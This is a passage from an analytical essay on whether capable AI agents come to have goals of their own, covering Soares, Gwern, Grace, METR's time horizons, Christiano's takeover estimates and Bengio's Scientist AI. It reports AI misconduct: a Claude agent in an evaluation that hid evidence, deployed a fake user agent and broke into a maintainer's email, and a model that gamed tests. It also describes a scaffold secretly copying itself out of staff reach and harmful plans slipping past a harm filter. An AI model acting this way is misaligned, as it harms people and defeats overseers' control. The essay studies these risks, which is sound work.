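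The first two cases support the claim about steering, since each model found a way past an obstacle to completing its task. Claude's cheating fits the claim about targets better, because the model got the tests to pass, whereas the users wanted working code. No model in the three cases abandoned its task for an unrelated project.

Soares half concedes a difficulty in this argument when he calls his point "almost tautological". If wanting just means getting past obstacles, and long tasks are those with many obstacles, then systems that are good at long tasks want things by definition. That makes the claim impossible to refute, but it alone is not enough to predict what a system will do once the task is over, or when its task conflicts with something else.

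A reader who later reviewed Soares's post thought its main insight was correct and hardly new. Investors complain that language models cannot found and run a company, while other people are relieved that the models do not pursue long-term goals on their own. Both groups are describing the same shortcoming, so fixing it for the investors would also remove the reason for relief. But the reviewer saw several ways this might still end well. An AI could want to finish its task but care more about acting with integrity when the two conflict, as happens with people. Its wanting might not carry over to unusual situations in which it would benefit from betraying its developers. Or people could choose not to build systems that pursue long-term goals unaided, and keep a person in charge of the decisions.

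### Why people build agents

Holden Karnofsky proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to someone else. He called such a system a tool, as opposed to an agent, which makes the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself.

Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that tool AIs would lose to agent AIs in the market. One reason is that human supervision takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI spends nine hours on a job and a person spends one hour checking it. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 1.9 hours, and removing the person saves more than half. Gwern's own example is high-speed trading, where a firm whose human overseers cause half the delay can never do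 more than double its speed while it keeps them. The overseers may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams often lost because the human had made a mistake.

Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to think will learn more than one that cannot. An agent can always do what a tool does by only answering, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

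The first of these arguments has held up well. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the large AI companies are openly trying to build agents because their customers want them. But Gwern uses "agent" to mean a system that acts without waiting for a person. A company can have a strong commercial reason to remove the person who approves each step without having any reason to want a system that cares about anything after the job is finished.

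Grace's main complaint in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) was that she suspected writers were using "goal-directed" for several different things. The dangerous kind is the consistent pursuit of one ranking of all possible outcomes, since such a system would benefit from controlling anything that gives it leverage over the outcome. She thought economic pressure might favour "weak pseudo-agents", systems that make some result much more likely without looking for every possible way to produce it. For example, a household robot that consists of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway, might tidy a house reliably. But it would not discover strange new methods of tidying, and nothing in it would lead it to improve itself.

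Grace added that if systems closer to the dangerous kind tend to cause damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to avoid them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company succeed in unexpected ways. She also pointed out that short-term goals give little reason to gather power. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game should not spend that time raising money to improve their chess.

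In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) accepted that a system could drive a car without being dangerous. They argued that whether a system is dangerous depends on how hard its objective is. If all of humanity cannot currently achieve something, then a system that reliably achieves it must, almost by definition, find routes that nobody has found, which Grace's robot cannot do. They expected most of these routes to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expected competition to keep making the objectives harder. For example, an AI that places political advertisements might win an election safely until the other party gets one too. They agreed that customers would avoid systems they knew to be dangerous, but thought that the damage might be hard to see, or that safety methods might work up to some level of ability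 and then fail suddenly.

They answer the robot example, but they conclude too quickly that new routes will be dangerous. How dangerous a new route is likely to be depends on what the search can reach, and a search can be narrow even when the problem is hard. A program that searches for a stronger alloy may find a recipe that no metallurgist would have tried, but it will only consider recipes. The routes to winning an election go through voters, money and rivals. The economic argument is strongest for jobs such as running a company, where the customer wants the system to be able to reach almost anything.

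### Tasks that take a working week

In 2023 Soares could point to the weakness of language models at long tasks. METR now measures how well a model handles such tasks by its "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model has a one in two chance of success. To estimate this, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, records how long they take, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable figures above 16 hours.

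*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a November update with harder tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length, the model's horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from GPT-5's horizon to forty hours takes just over four doublings, or about fifteen months at that rate, which agrees well with the dates.

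The trend is more certain than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so forty hours could be anything from 17 to 92.

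Results from ordinary work are also much less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their own use of AI. For tasks that the models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

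Even on the lower figures, the ability that Soares said was missing now exists, at least for software. It is harder to tell from the chart whether the wanting has grown with it. A time horizon measures how long a task takes people, so a model can complete a day's work without having to recover from a setback. METR notes that AI agents often write in one attempt what a person would write by trial and error. METR also designs most of its tasks to be self-contained, with a clear test of success, so the model does not have to decide what counts as finishing.

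*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* comes closer to the behaviour Soares had in mind. The study started from the hypothesis that persistence and adaptability come before success at long tasks, and used quick, simple tests to measure such traits. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Soares would predict this correlation, but so would anyone who thinks that better models are better at most things, including adapting.

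### Whose goal is it?

Paul Christiano gave the most prominent recent statement of the worry in November 2026, in a series of public lectures in Toronto. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) recounts in *Driverless* that he began by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that "AI systems pursuing goals" would make the important decisions on Earth and nobody could stop them. He found it hard to say how high the risk was, but called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

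These are one expert's judgements, and his reasons differ from Soares's. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) traces the trouble to training that rewards models for high scores, which they can learn to get without helping anyone. But Christiano's main example is one Soares could have used. During a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent working on a challenge posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The project's human maintainer was in its way. The agent hid the evidence, set up a second agent that posed as a user and argued for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

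Nobody had listed that maintainer as an obstacle, but the agent treated him or her as a problem to solve, much as a better-behaved agent would treat twelve rejected invoices. Yet its goal came from the people who set the challenge. Given a different challenge, the same model would presumably have worked just as hard at something else.

Readers raised this objection to Soares's argument as soon as he published it. Suppose someone asks a language model which action would best bring about X, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. The whole arrangement will steer towards X past all sorts of obstacles, so in Soares's sense it wants X. But if the person types Y the next morning, it will steer towards Y, and nothing in it will defend X. Similarly, Stockfish plays Black as well as White, and if one person uses it for both sides, it will spend the whole game choosing moves against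 the position it has just built. A goal of this kind ends with the task, and people can change it by changing the instruction, which they could not do with the AI that Soares and Yudkowsky fear.

The best reply is that only the goal is borrowed. A system that can notice that something has gone wrong, find the cause and get round it can use those skills for any goal it acquires, not just for invoices or security challenges. The goal might come from a careless instruction, an intruder or an accident of training. Soares calls the finished product a "generalized obstacle-surmounting engine", and warns that it may treat someone who tries to switch it off as one more obstacle. The Claude agent also shows that a system can do harm while it pursues a borrowed goal, and longer tasks allow more time for that harm.

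A general ability to pursue goals makes a lasting goal more dangerous if a system has one, but does not show that it has one. Defenders of the argument sometimes add that people take on assigned tasks for reasons of their own. An accountant who spends a week on a stranger's invoices wants the salary or a good name, and will still want it after the invoices are done. Perhaps a model that reliably takes up whatever task it is given also has a standing aim that this serves, such as pleasing whoever is judging it. That is possible, but the comparison assumes what it needs to prove, which is that some further aim lies behind the model's behavior. Training may simply have shaped the model to respond that way, as a well-trained rat may press a lever out of habit.

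An evaluator could learn more by adapting the test that made the rats' sugar worthless. They could cancel the invoice transfer halfway through but leave the agent able to finish it. If the agent stops, its persistence depended on the assignment. If it continues in secret, the instruction no longer explains its behaviour, and the evaluator would have to look for an aim that the cancellation did not remove.

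## The view that intelligence needs no goals of its own

Anyone who expects the agent to stop when the company cancels its invoice transfer is probably relying on a view of action that goes back to David Hume. In this view, beliefs describe the world and desires supply the goals. Knowing more makes a goal easier to reach but does not provide one, so a machine could know everything about invoices and databases and still have no desire to do anything about them.

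In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg use this picture to argue that a narrow program cannot turn itself into a general agent. They have in mind a scenario they attribute to Bostrom, in which a program gets better at a limited job, starts to improve itself, and acquires wide-ranging aims as it does so.

They define desiring something as being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. This requires no feelings, and they are willing to attribute desires to a machine whenever doing so helps predict what it will do.

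Proponents of this view start from a difference in how beliefs and desires change. Someone who believes that it is raining can look out of the window and find out that it isn't. Looking cannot show that a wish for rain is mistaken, because a wish doesn't describe the weather. Learning about the world therefore adds beliefs but cannot by itself add a desire. A new desire has to come from one the agent already has, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.

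They call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in a diverse set of situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because it leads to a desire for salad when salad is available and to other desires in other situations. AlphaZero's desire is to arrange the pieces on a digital chessboard into a winning position. This can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not a desire about anything off the board. AlphaZero does not even want to win chess matches. If it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

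A machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible is less limited than AlphaZero, because almost anything can affect the supply of paperclips. If it learned that people meant to stop it, it would want to remove the threat. If beating AlphaZero would get it more paperclips, it would want to learn chess, but no improvement in AlphaZero's play could lead it to want paperclips.

The last premise is that a desire cannot produce another desire more productive than itself. A general agent needs productive desires and a narrow system has none, so a narrow system cannot become a general agent on its own.

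This premise is nearly true by definition. If a desire's productivity includes everything the desire could lead to, then whatever it does lead to has already been counted. So the argument depends heavily on knowing what a machine wants, which may be hard to tell. Jebari and Lundborg themselves imagine an "Iron Ore AI" that wants to produce pig iron but has few beliefs and little intelligence, so its makers take it for a specialised tool. As it learns more, it discovers that there is ore under people's towns and starts planning to clear them. Jebari and Lundborg think nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake, though they don't argue for this in full. But until it learns about that ore, the machine may behave exactly like one whose desires really are narrow.

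Jebari and Lundborg also discuss an example from the physicist Max Tegmark, in which a computer earns points when its character rescues sheep in a maze. It learns to avoid a wolf that would kill the character, and Tegmark concludes that it has acquired a goal of self-preservation. They reply that it has only learned which sequence of moves scores best, and that it would not avoid other predators. Adding another predator would be a good test, much like moving the horizontal lines in front of a *Portia* spider, but the result would probably depend on the training. A program trained on only one maze could memorise the moves, but one trained on thousands of mazes, with different predators in each, would do better by learning to avoid danger in general.

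### Desires that come from training

An AI safety researcher who replied to the article pointed out that it misquotes Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, changing an agent's ability to achieve "goals" to its ability to achieve "its goals". With the extra word, AlphaZero can be called superintelligent with respect to its own narrow aim. By the same definition, a rock whose goal was never to do anything would also be superintelligent, since it would outperform people, who eventually have to eat. The researcher is right about the definition, but the correction doesn't undermine the argument about desires, which requires only that a program can be extremely good at something narrow, whatever one calls that.

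The researcher also objected to Jebari and Lundborg's claim that simple devices have desires. Jebari and Lundborg say that a thermostat has no desire about the room's temperature and desires only to switch on the air conditioning at a certain reading, which is why it doesn't close the blinds on a sunny day. The researcher's objection was that calling this rule a desire adds nothing to a description of the rule. One can say instead that somebody designed the device to keep rooms cool and that it works by following this rule.

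That is mostly a dispute about words, but it leads to a more serious one about how a machine gets its first desire if every desire comes from an earlier one. Before training, a neural network has no desires about the computer game StarCraft. An optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers based on its results, turns it into a network that plays to win, an aim it did not derive from any earlier desire.

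Jebari and Lundborg could answer that the optimiser is an outside influence, as a programmer would be. But one can equally treat the network and the optimiser as a single system, in which case the new aim came from inside it. So whether a machine became a general agent by itself or its developers made it one by accident may depend only on where one draws the system's boundary. Bostrom's example of agency emerging spontaneously was a powerful search through possible programs, which is much more like training than like a chess program computing its next move.

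Despite these objections, the argument is right that a finished program, no longer being trained, will not acquire a new final aim merely by working out more consequences of what it knows. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which a chess program becomes ambitious once it is clever enough. Jebari and Lundborg do not rule out general agency that comes from training or design. They accept that people could create it, and describe natural selection as "a kind of 'programmer'" that produced it in animals. In 2019 they thought machines with such broad aims were a long way off. Developers now train language models on an enormous range of text and tasks, and the argument does not show that models trained this way have narrow aims.

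### Where the will to survive comes from

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in his answer to Edge's *WHAT DO YOU THINK ABOUT MACHINES THAT THINK?* (2015) that if natural selection gave animals their desires, a machine that never went through it might lack the worst of them. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", he wrote, and he attributed history's despots to how evolution shaped humans. He found it telling that people who predict disaster seldom imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, he compared the fear of clever machines to a fear that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle.

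In *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun applied the same reasoning to survival. They argued that AI never needed to evolve, so it did not develop the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. *the selfish machine*, an essay that questions this reassurance, quotes LeCun's conclusion that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled", so intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

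Pinker, Zador and LeCun are right that ability does not bring a fear of death with it, but natural selection is only one source of drives. As Bostrom argued, an agent with any lasting goal has a reason to stay in existence, even without an instinct to do so. Training that rewards results can favour systems that pursue them. A model that learns from human writing may also pick up human aims, and so acquire products of evolution indirectly. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio is especially worried about this last source. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that even ordinary human self-preservation could be dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities.

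Recent events also make it harder to rely on the evolutionary argument alone. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) described AI agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, although none of them had a survival instinct from natural selection. A developer who wants a capable system without drives would therefore have to block the other sources of drives as well, and two detailed proposals try to do this.

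### Many services, none in charge

The engineer Eric Drexler made the first proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought that AI research mostly produces systems that do particular jobs, so it was a mistake to picture advanced AI as one mind that grows by improving itself. He expected such systems to multiply into "comprehensive AI services", which together could do anything a general superintelligence could, including develop new services. Each would perform a bounded task with limited time and computing power, then stop.

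A bounded task can require broad knowledge. A good translation service needs to know about law, cooking and football because people write about all of them, but its job is only to turn one text into another.

Suppose a company wants a better battery. One AI service searches the literature and another proposes materials for the electrolyte. A third simulates how those materials would behave, and a fourth checks for fire risks. The company's engineers choose among the results and order the next round. None of the services needs to have the goal of getting the battery to market. Drexler thought AI research could work the same way. Some services could propose new designs while others trained and tested them, so progress could become very fast without any system rewriting itself.

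But real projects rarely divide so neatly. If one service's best electrolyte corrodes another's casing, somebody has to notice and change both services' tasks. As long as engineers do this, the overall goal is theirs. If they hand the job to a coordinating service, that service has to do the kind of steering Soares had in mind. Drexler's limits on time and resources would still end the steering, but a company could raise those limits, and would have a commercial reason to if the coordinator did its job well.

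### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Bengio proposes a powerful AI system, which he calls Scientist AI, designed to have knowledge but no goals of its own. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. He launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

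In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues divided agency into three pillars: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness. They claimed that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the way people fear. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, unlike an ordinary classifier, which learns to estimate the probability that an example belongs to a category.

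They add that a classifier does have a preference if its training counts one category twice as heavily as the other. Suppose a program estimates the chance that a scan shows a tumour, and 30 per cent of a group of similar scans show one. Ordinary training would lead it to report 30 per cent for each scan in the group. If the trainers counted the scans with tumours double, it would learn to report about 46 per cent, so its answer would reflect what the trainers cared about as well as what the scans showed. Scientist AI is supposed to have no such preference.

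Scientist AI takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the system is asked whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and might reply 0.05. Ideally, this number would come from Bayesian inference. The system would start with a very large set of possible explanations of the world and treat shorter ones as more probable. It would then adjust each probability according to how well the explanation fitted the data, and average the explanations' predictions, giving more weight to the more probable ones. Every extra bit in an explanation halves its starting probability, so adding ten bits of instructions that explained nothing would make it 1,024 times less probable at the start. Bengio and colleagues expect this penalty to work against theories with hidden agendas. No computer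 could carry out the whole calculation, so a neural network would approximate it.

Two features of the training are meant to keep Scientist AI from acquiring goals. The first is the data. A language model learns to continue text, including text in which people plead, boast and lie, whereas Scientist AI would learn from records of who said what. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record that the company said so on a certain date, and the system would have to work out whether the product was safe or the company had some other reason to say so. It would therefore treat people's expressions of desire as facts to explain rather than text to imitate.

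The other feature is "consequence-invariance", which means that training never favours a version of the system because of what its answers cause. LawZero explains the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how the team will do in the World Cup. He could guarantee he was right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A predictor whose score depended on later events might learn to do something similar. Scientist AI's score depends only on a fixed set of past data. Under this rule, engineers may not even choose between two versions by checking which made better forecasts after release.

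The system can still forecast the effects of its own answers if asked, and a built-in safety check requests these forecasts. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the system puts the chance at 55 per cent. Before releasing this number, it estimates the probability of harm if the user sees it and the probability if the user gets no answer. LawZero imagines that the first estimate is 30 per cent. If the second is 1 per cent, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the system would decline to give one.

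### What the safety proof covers

The newest version of the argument is mathematical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, proved a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any distance from the ideal answers, counting all possible predictors before training has had any effect. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share. If R were at most one in a billion and C at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

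The value of the result depends on whether C and R are really small. The case for a small C is that training gets no signal about consequences, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. The case for a small R is that a serious harm would require many wrong safety judgements that fit together. Suppose a predictor can make errors on a million questions, and a certain harm depends on 100 of them. If the errors are spread at random, about one ten-thousandth of the total squared error will fall on those 100. The paper's formula for this idealised case implies that the probability of ten times that share falling there is below 10^(−300).

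But neural networks' errors are not random. For example, a network with a mistaken model of how persuasion works could underestimate the harm in thousands of answers because of that one mistake, without any plan to deceive. Bengio and colleagues recognise that their estimate can fail if training hardly penalises the errors that matter for harm. They also leave out several problems, including misuse and harm from unintended errors that do not combine in this way. They specify what their data preparation method must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it.

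The theorem is also about danger, which is not quite the same as having goals, so a predictor with a secret goal that it never managed to advance would count as safe. Bengio made the stronger claim in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, where he argued that predictors with agency fill an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. The best support for this is consequence-invariance, which removes the most obvious reason for a predictor to develop a goal but does not rule out a goal-seeking process forming inside the network as a by-product of learning to predict. The 2026 paper argues that such a process would have to show up in the system's stated explanations or else cause a penalized pattern of errors, but it acknowledges that some of what the network represents may never appear in words.

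### Asking a predictor for plans

Suppose, though, that Scientist AI works as intended, and a charity uses it to keep a website online for a year. A short program, which engineers call a scaffold, generates a thousand possible plans. For each plan, it asks Scientist AI how likely the site is to be online in a year if someone follows that plan. It picks the plan with the highest probability, carries out the first step, adds the result to its next question and starts again.

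One plan leaves the charity's staff in full control, and the predictor gives it 93 per cent. Another secretly copies the site and the scaffold onto rented servers that the staff cannot reach. The predictor gives this one 97 per cent, because nobody could then switch the site off by mistake. Both numbers are the predictor's actual estimates, and the scaffold chooses the second plan.

The predictor still has no goal. If a programmer changed "highest" to "lowest" in one line of the scaffold, the predictor would answer any given question as before, but its answers would help just as well to take the site down. The whole system does have a goal, like the similar loop that readers described to Soares, and protecting itself serves that goal even though no part of it has survival as a goal of its own. Jebari and Lundborg's argument allows for this, since the goal came from whoever wrote the scaffold.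 It is also a productive goal in their sense, because almost anything can affect whether a website stays online.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, even by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and then doing it. A person who asks what a ruthless manager would do, and then does it, will act ruthlessly even if the predictor has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledged that merely asking for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, because selecting plans that are likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward.

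Much the same is true of Drexler's services. A planning service that returns a plan and stops has no goal of getting it followed, but a coordinator that carries out the service's plans and keeps requesting better ones does the same job as the scaffold.

Bengio's main defence is to have the predictor check every proposed action for harm. In *AI Safety*, for example, a scaffold proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor first forecasts the consequences. This should work well for a single patch, but it is less reliable when the scaffold searches through many plans, because the search can find harmful plans that the check misses. Suppose that 100 of the thousand website plans are harmful and the check catches 99 per cent of harmful plans, so that on average one gets through. A random choice from the approved plans would be harmful about once in 900 times. But if the harmful plans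 are also the most effective, the scaffold will choose one whenever any gets through, which will happen about 63 per cent of the time. The proof does not cover this case, since Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built on top of the predictor for later work.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) criticises the use of Scientist AI to guard other systems. Its theorems imply that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful model. Bengio and colleagues had said the guard must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. That would avoid the problem, but then it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI, since the predictor could do the thinking for a scaffold instead. Bengio seems to be moving in that direction. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he said he had extended the design and believed the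 same honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

Critics doubt that this will be as reliable in practice, and some expect it to come too late to matter. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that the long-term plan involves training the system from scratch, although Bengio argues that developers could build it in stages at no extra cost.

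Even if the extension works, the resulting agent would still have a goal, but the goal would be written in code that people can read and change. This is an advantage over a goal hidden among the billions of numbers in a neural network. The charity's staff could open the scaffold, see what the agent was trying to maximise and delete the line, as long as they did so before it carried out its plan to copy itself somewhere they could not reach.

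## The view that only self-maintaining beings have purposes of their own

The goal in the charity's scaffold came from the person who wrote it. According to the organisational account of purpose, a view in the philosophy of biology, only a being that has to keep itself in existence can have purposes of its own. On this view, the goals of every machine so far have likewise come from people.

A purpose is extrinsic if it comes from outside the thing that has it, as a knife's purpose comes from the people who make and use it. It is intrinsic if it arises from the thing's own activity. A blunt knife is bad for the cook but not for the knife, whereas running out of food is bad for a bacterium even if the bacterium is of no use to anyone.

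Nahas finds this contrast in both Aristotle and Immanuel Kant. Kant thought that organisms, like artefacts, have an intricate order that matter left to itself would be very unlikely to produce. But organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce, and he described each of their parts as both a means and an end for the others.

Early writers on cybernetics used feedback to explain the behavior of torpedoes and cats in the same way. The philosopher Hans Jonas replied that this confuses serving a purpose with having one. A machine that overcorrects may move much like a patient these writers described, whose hand overshoots while lifting a glass of water to drink. For Jonas, only the patient has failed at something, because the machine wasn't trying to do anything.

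The philosopher Georges Canguilhem gave a historical explanation for the confusion. Anyone who worked a pulley by hand had to see it as an extension of the human body. Once machines stored their own energy and ran unattended, people could easily forget that the machines still depended on them.

### How a cell keeps itself going

Jonas traced purpose to metabolism. A stone continues to exist if left alone, but an organism must constantly take in matter and energy and rebuild itself, or it dies. Later theorists made this more exact by defining a constraint as a structure that channels a process while staying the same itself, as an engine's cylinder channels burning fuel into the movement of a piston. A set of constraints is "closed" if each one depends on at least one other in the set, and at least one other depends on it.

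*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes how a living cell maintains itself. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the right chemical surroundings, which the cell maintains by moving substances across a membrane made of those same fats and proteins. An engine has many constraints too, but its cylinder does not make or mend its pistons. A candle flame keeps itself going for a while, but it does not build structures that build other structures.

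On this account, a heart's function is to pump blood because pumping keeps the body alive, and the body in turn maintains the heart. Making a thumping sound is not a function of the heart because the sound doesn't help maintain the body. This function can be identified without knowing how hearts evolved, whereas the more common view defines a function by what natural selection favoured.

The philosopher Luca Corti, whose criticism Nahas reports, doubts that the account explains why a heart *ought* to pump. A cell may need to do something to keep existing, but it does not follow that the cell should do it unless the cell's existence already has some value. The account explains what an organism needs in order to continue, but calling that "good for" the organism requires a further premise.

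### From staying alive to wanting a drink

The account also seems to allow only one goal, to go on existing. Yet people smoke, and salmon swim upriver to breed and then die. Jaeger says that most organisms that sacrifice themselves do so for their offspring or relatives, but that explanation relies on natural selection, which the account was supposed to do without. A defender could say that the self-maintaining organisation spans several generations, but then the purpose would seem to belong to the lineage and not to the salmon.

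Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, give an account of how a single self-maintaining being can have many goals. They begin with habits, which maintain themselves much as a river deepens the bed that guides its water. They compare a single habit to a parasite. But a large number of habits that depend on one another make up an identity, which can hold together or fall apart, and maintaining that identity is different from keeping the body alive. Smoking, for example, can be part of a person's identity even though it damages their lungs.

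In this picture, goals are "second-order constraints", which shape how habits combine. They resemble attractors, the states a system tends to move towards, but Barandiaran and Rama point out that a goal cannot just be the state a system ends up in. If it were, no system could fail to reach its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. A goal guides behaviour for a time, and then another replaces it.

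One example is a party guest who wants ginger ale in a particular tall glass. There is none in the fridge or the pantry, and the shop does not have the right brand, so the guest tries a café and then comes back to look for the glass. The drink is a means to feeling at ease among friends, which in turn serves higher goals, up to maintaining the guest's whole way of behaving. If every way of getting the drink fails, the guest can give it up and pursue the higher goal in some other way.

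Nahas criticises an earlier theory that gives each habit its own purpose. That theory would imply that a diner waves at a waiter in order to be able to wave again, when the diner obviously wants the waiter's attention. Barandiaran and Rama largely avoid this problem by giving the purpose to the whole web of habits, although it is still hard to believe that the diner waves to preserve an identity.

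Proponents of this view also require that failure have consequences. Infants aged eight to 12 months who have found a toy in one place several times often reach for that place again, even after watching an adult hide it somewhere else. When they don't find it, they look more at the people around them, and after some further trials they search in the right place. A washing machine stuck on one cycle doesn't adjust its behavior in this way.

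But the agent that moved the invoices would do well on this test too. Barandiaran and Rama accept that artefacts can be goal-directed towards ends that people set, but deny that such systems are "genuinely teleological", because the systems do not pursue these goals as part of any effort to maintain themselves. The agent and the party guest therefore differ in what their goals ultimately serve, and this difference may not show in how they deal with an obstacle.

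### Jaeger's case against artificial agents

Jaeger thinks the term "AI agent" is a misnomer and should be dropped. He argues that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, even when training conveys them so indirectly that they are hard to see. An organism grows its own senses and limbs, while a program relies on engineers for its hardware and for every connection to the world. The program also has nothing to lose, since people can store it, erase it and reload it without affecting how well it works.

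Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) reach a similar conclusion about ChatGPT in *Transforming Agency*. They argue that it does not produce itself and that what it does has no direct effect on it. They also argue that it generates no norms or goals of its own and is not the sustained source of its exchanges with people. They call it a "library-that-talks", which can take part in tasks with a purposeful structure without having purposes of its own.

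Jaeger goes much further, arguing that algorithms operate in a "small world" where every problem is already well defined, so they cannot handle the vague and misleading problems that organisms face. He concludes that artificial general intelligence is extremely unlikely with present methods, and that an uncontrolled one is not a realistic worry.

That is a claim about ability, and it does not follow from the claim that a machine's goals come from outside. Later developments also count against it. In 2023 Jaeger expected algorithms to keep relying on people to mediate their effects on the world. Agents now run commands themselves, and the Claude agent that broke into a maintainer's email was dealing with a problem that nobody had defined for it. Jaeger could answer that even this was a small world, because everything the agent dealt with reached it as data. In that case, a system in a small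 world can still do much of what worries people.

### Two brains in the same world

If having purposes depends on how a system is organised, two systems could perform equally well even though only one has purposes. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) used simulated evolution to look for such a difference.

The simulated creatures, or "animats", lived in a world 16 units by 36, where blocks fell one at a time, moving to the left or right. Each animat had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain could have up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, all on-off switches with no connections between them at the start. Fifty separate populations went through 60,000 generations of random mutation and selection for success at this task. Thirteen of them produced animats with perfect scores.

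Six of those thirteen had evolved brains with loops, and Albantakis compares one of these with a brain that has none. In the brain without loops, signals pass only from the sensors towards the motors, whereas the other brain also has two hidden elements that act on each other. An observer could describe either animat's behaviour perfectly by saying that it "tries" to catch small blocks and avoid large ones.

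Albantakis distinguishes them using integrated information theory, which was developed to explain consciousness. The theory gives each system a number, Φ, that measures how much its parts constrain one another. Roughly, Φ is the information that would be lost by cutting the system in two where the cut does the least damage. A network without loops has a Φ of zero, because at least one part is unaffected by the rest. The two linked elements have a Φ above zero, so the theory counts them as a single, causally autonomous whole, which does not include the sensors and motors.

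In the simulation, the two animats scored equally with different wiring, but the conclusion that only one brain contains a causally autonomous whole depends entirely on the theory, which is controversial. Someone who rejects the theory can accept all the results and conclude only that this task can be done with or without loops. The organisational account would not distinguish between the two animats, since neither builds or repairs itself. Albantakis does not say that the integrated animat has goals, and thinks the animats are still a long way from having any of their own.

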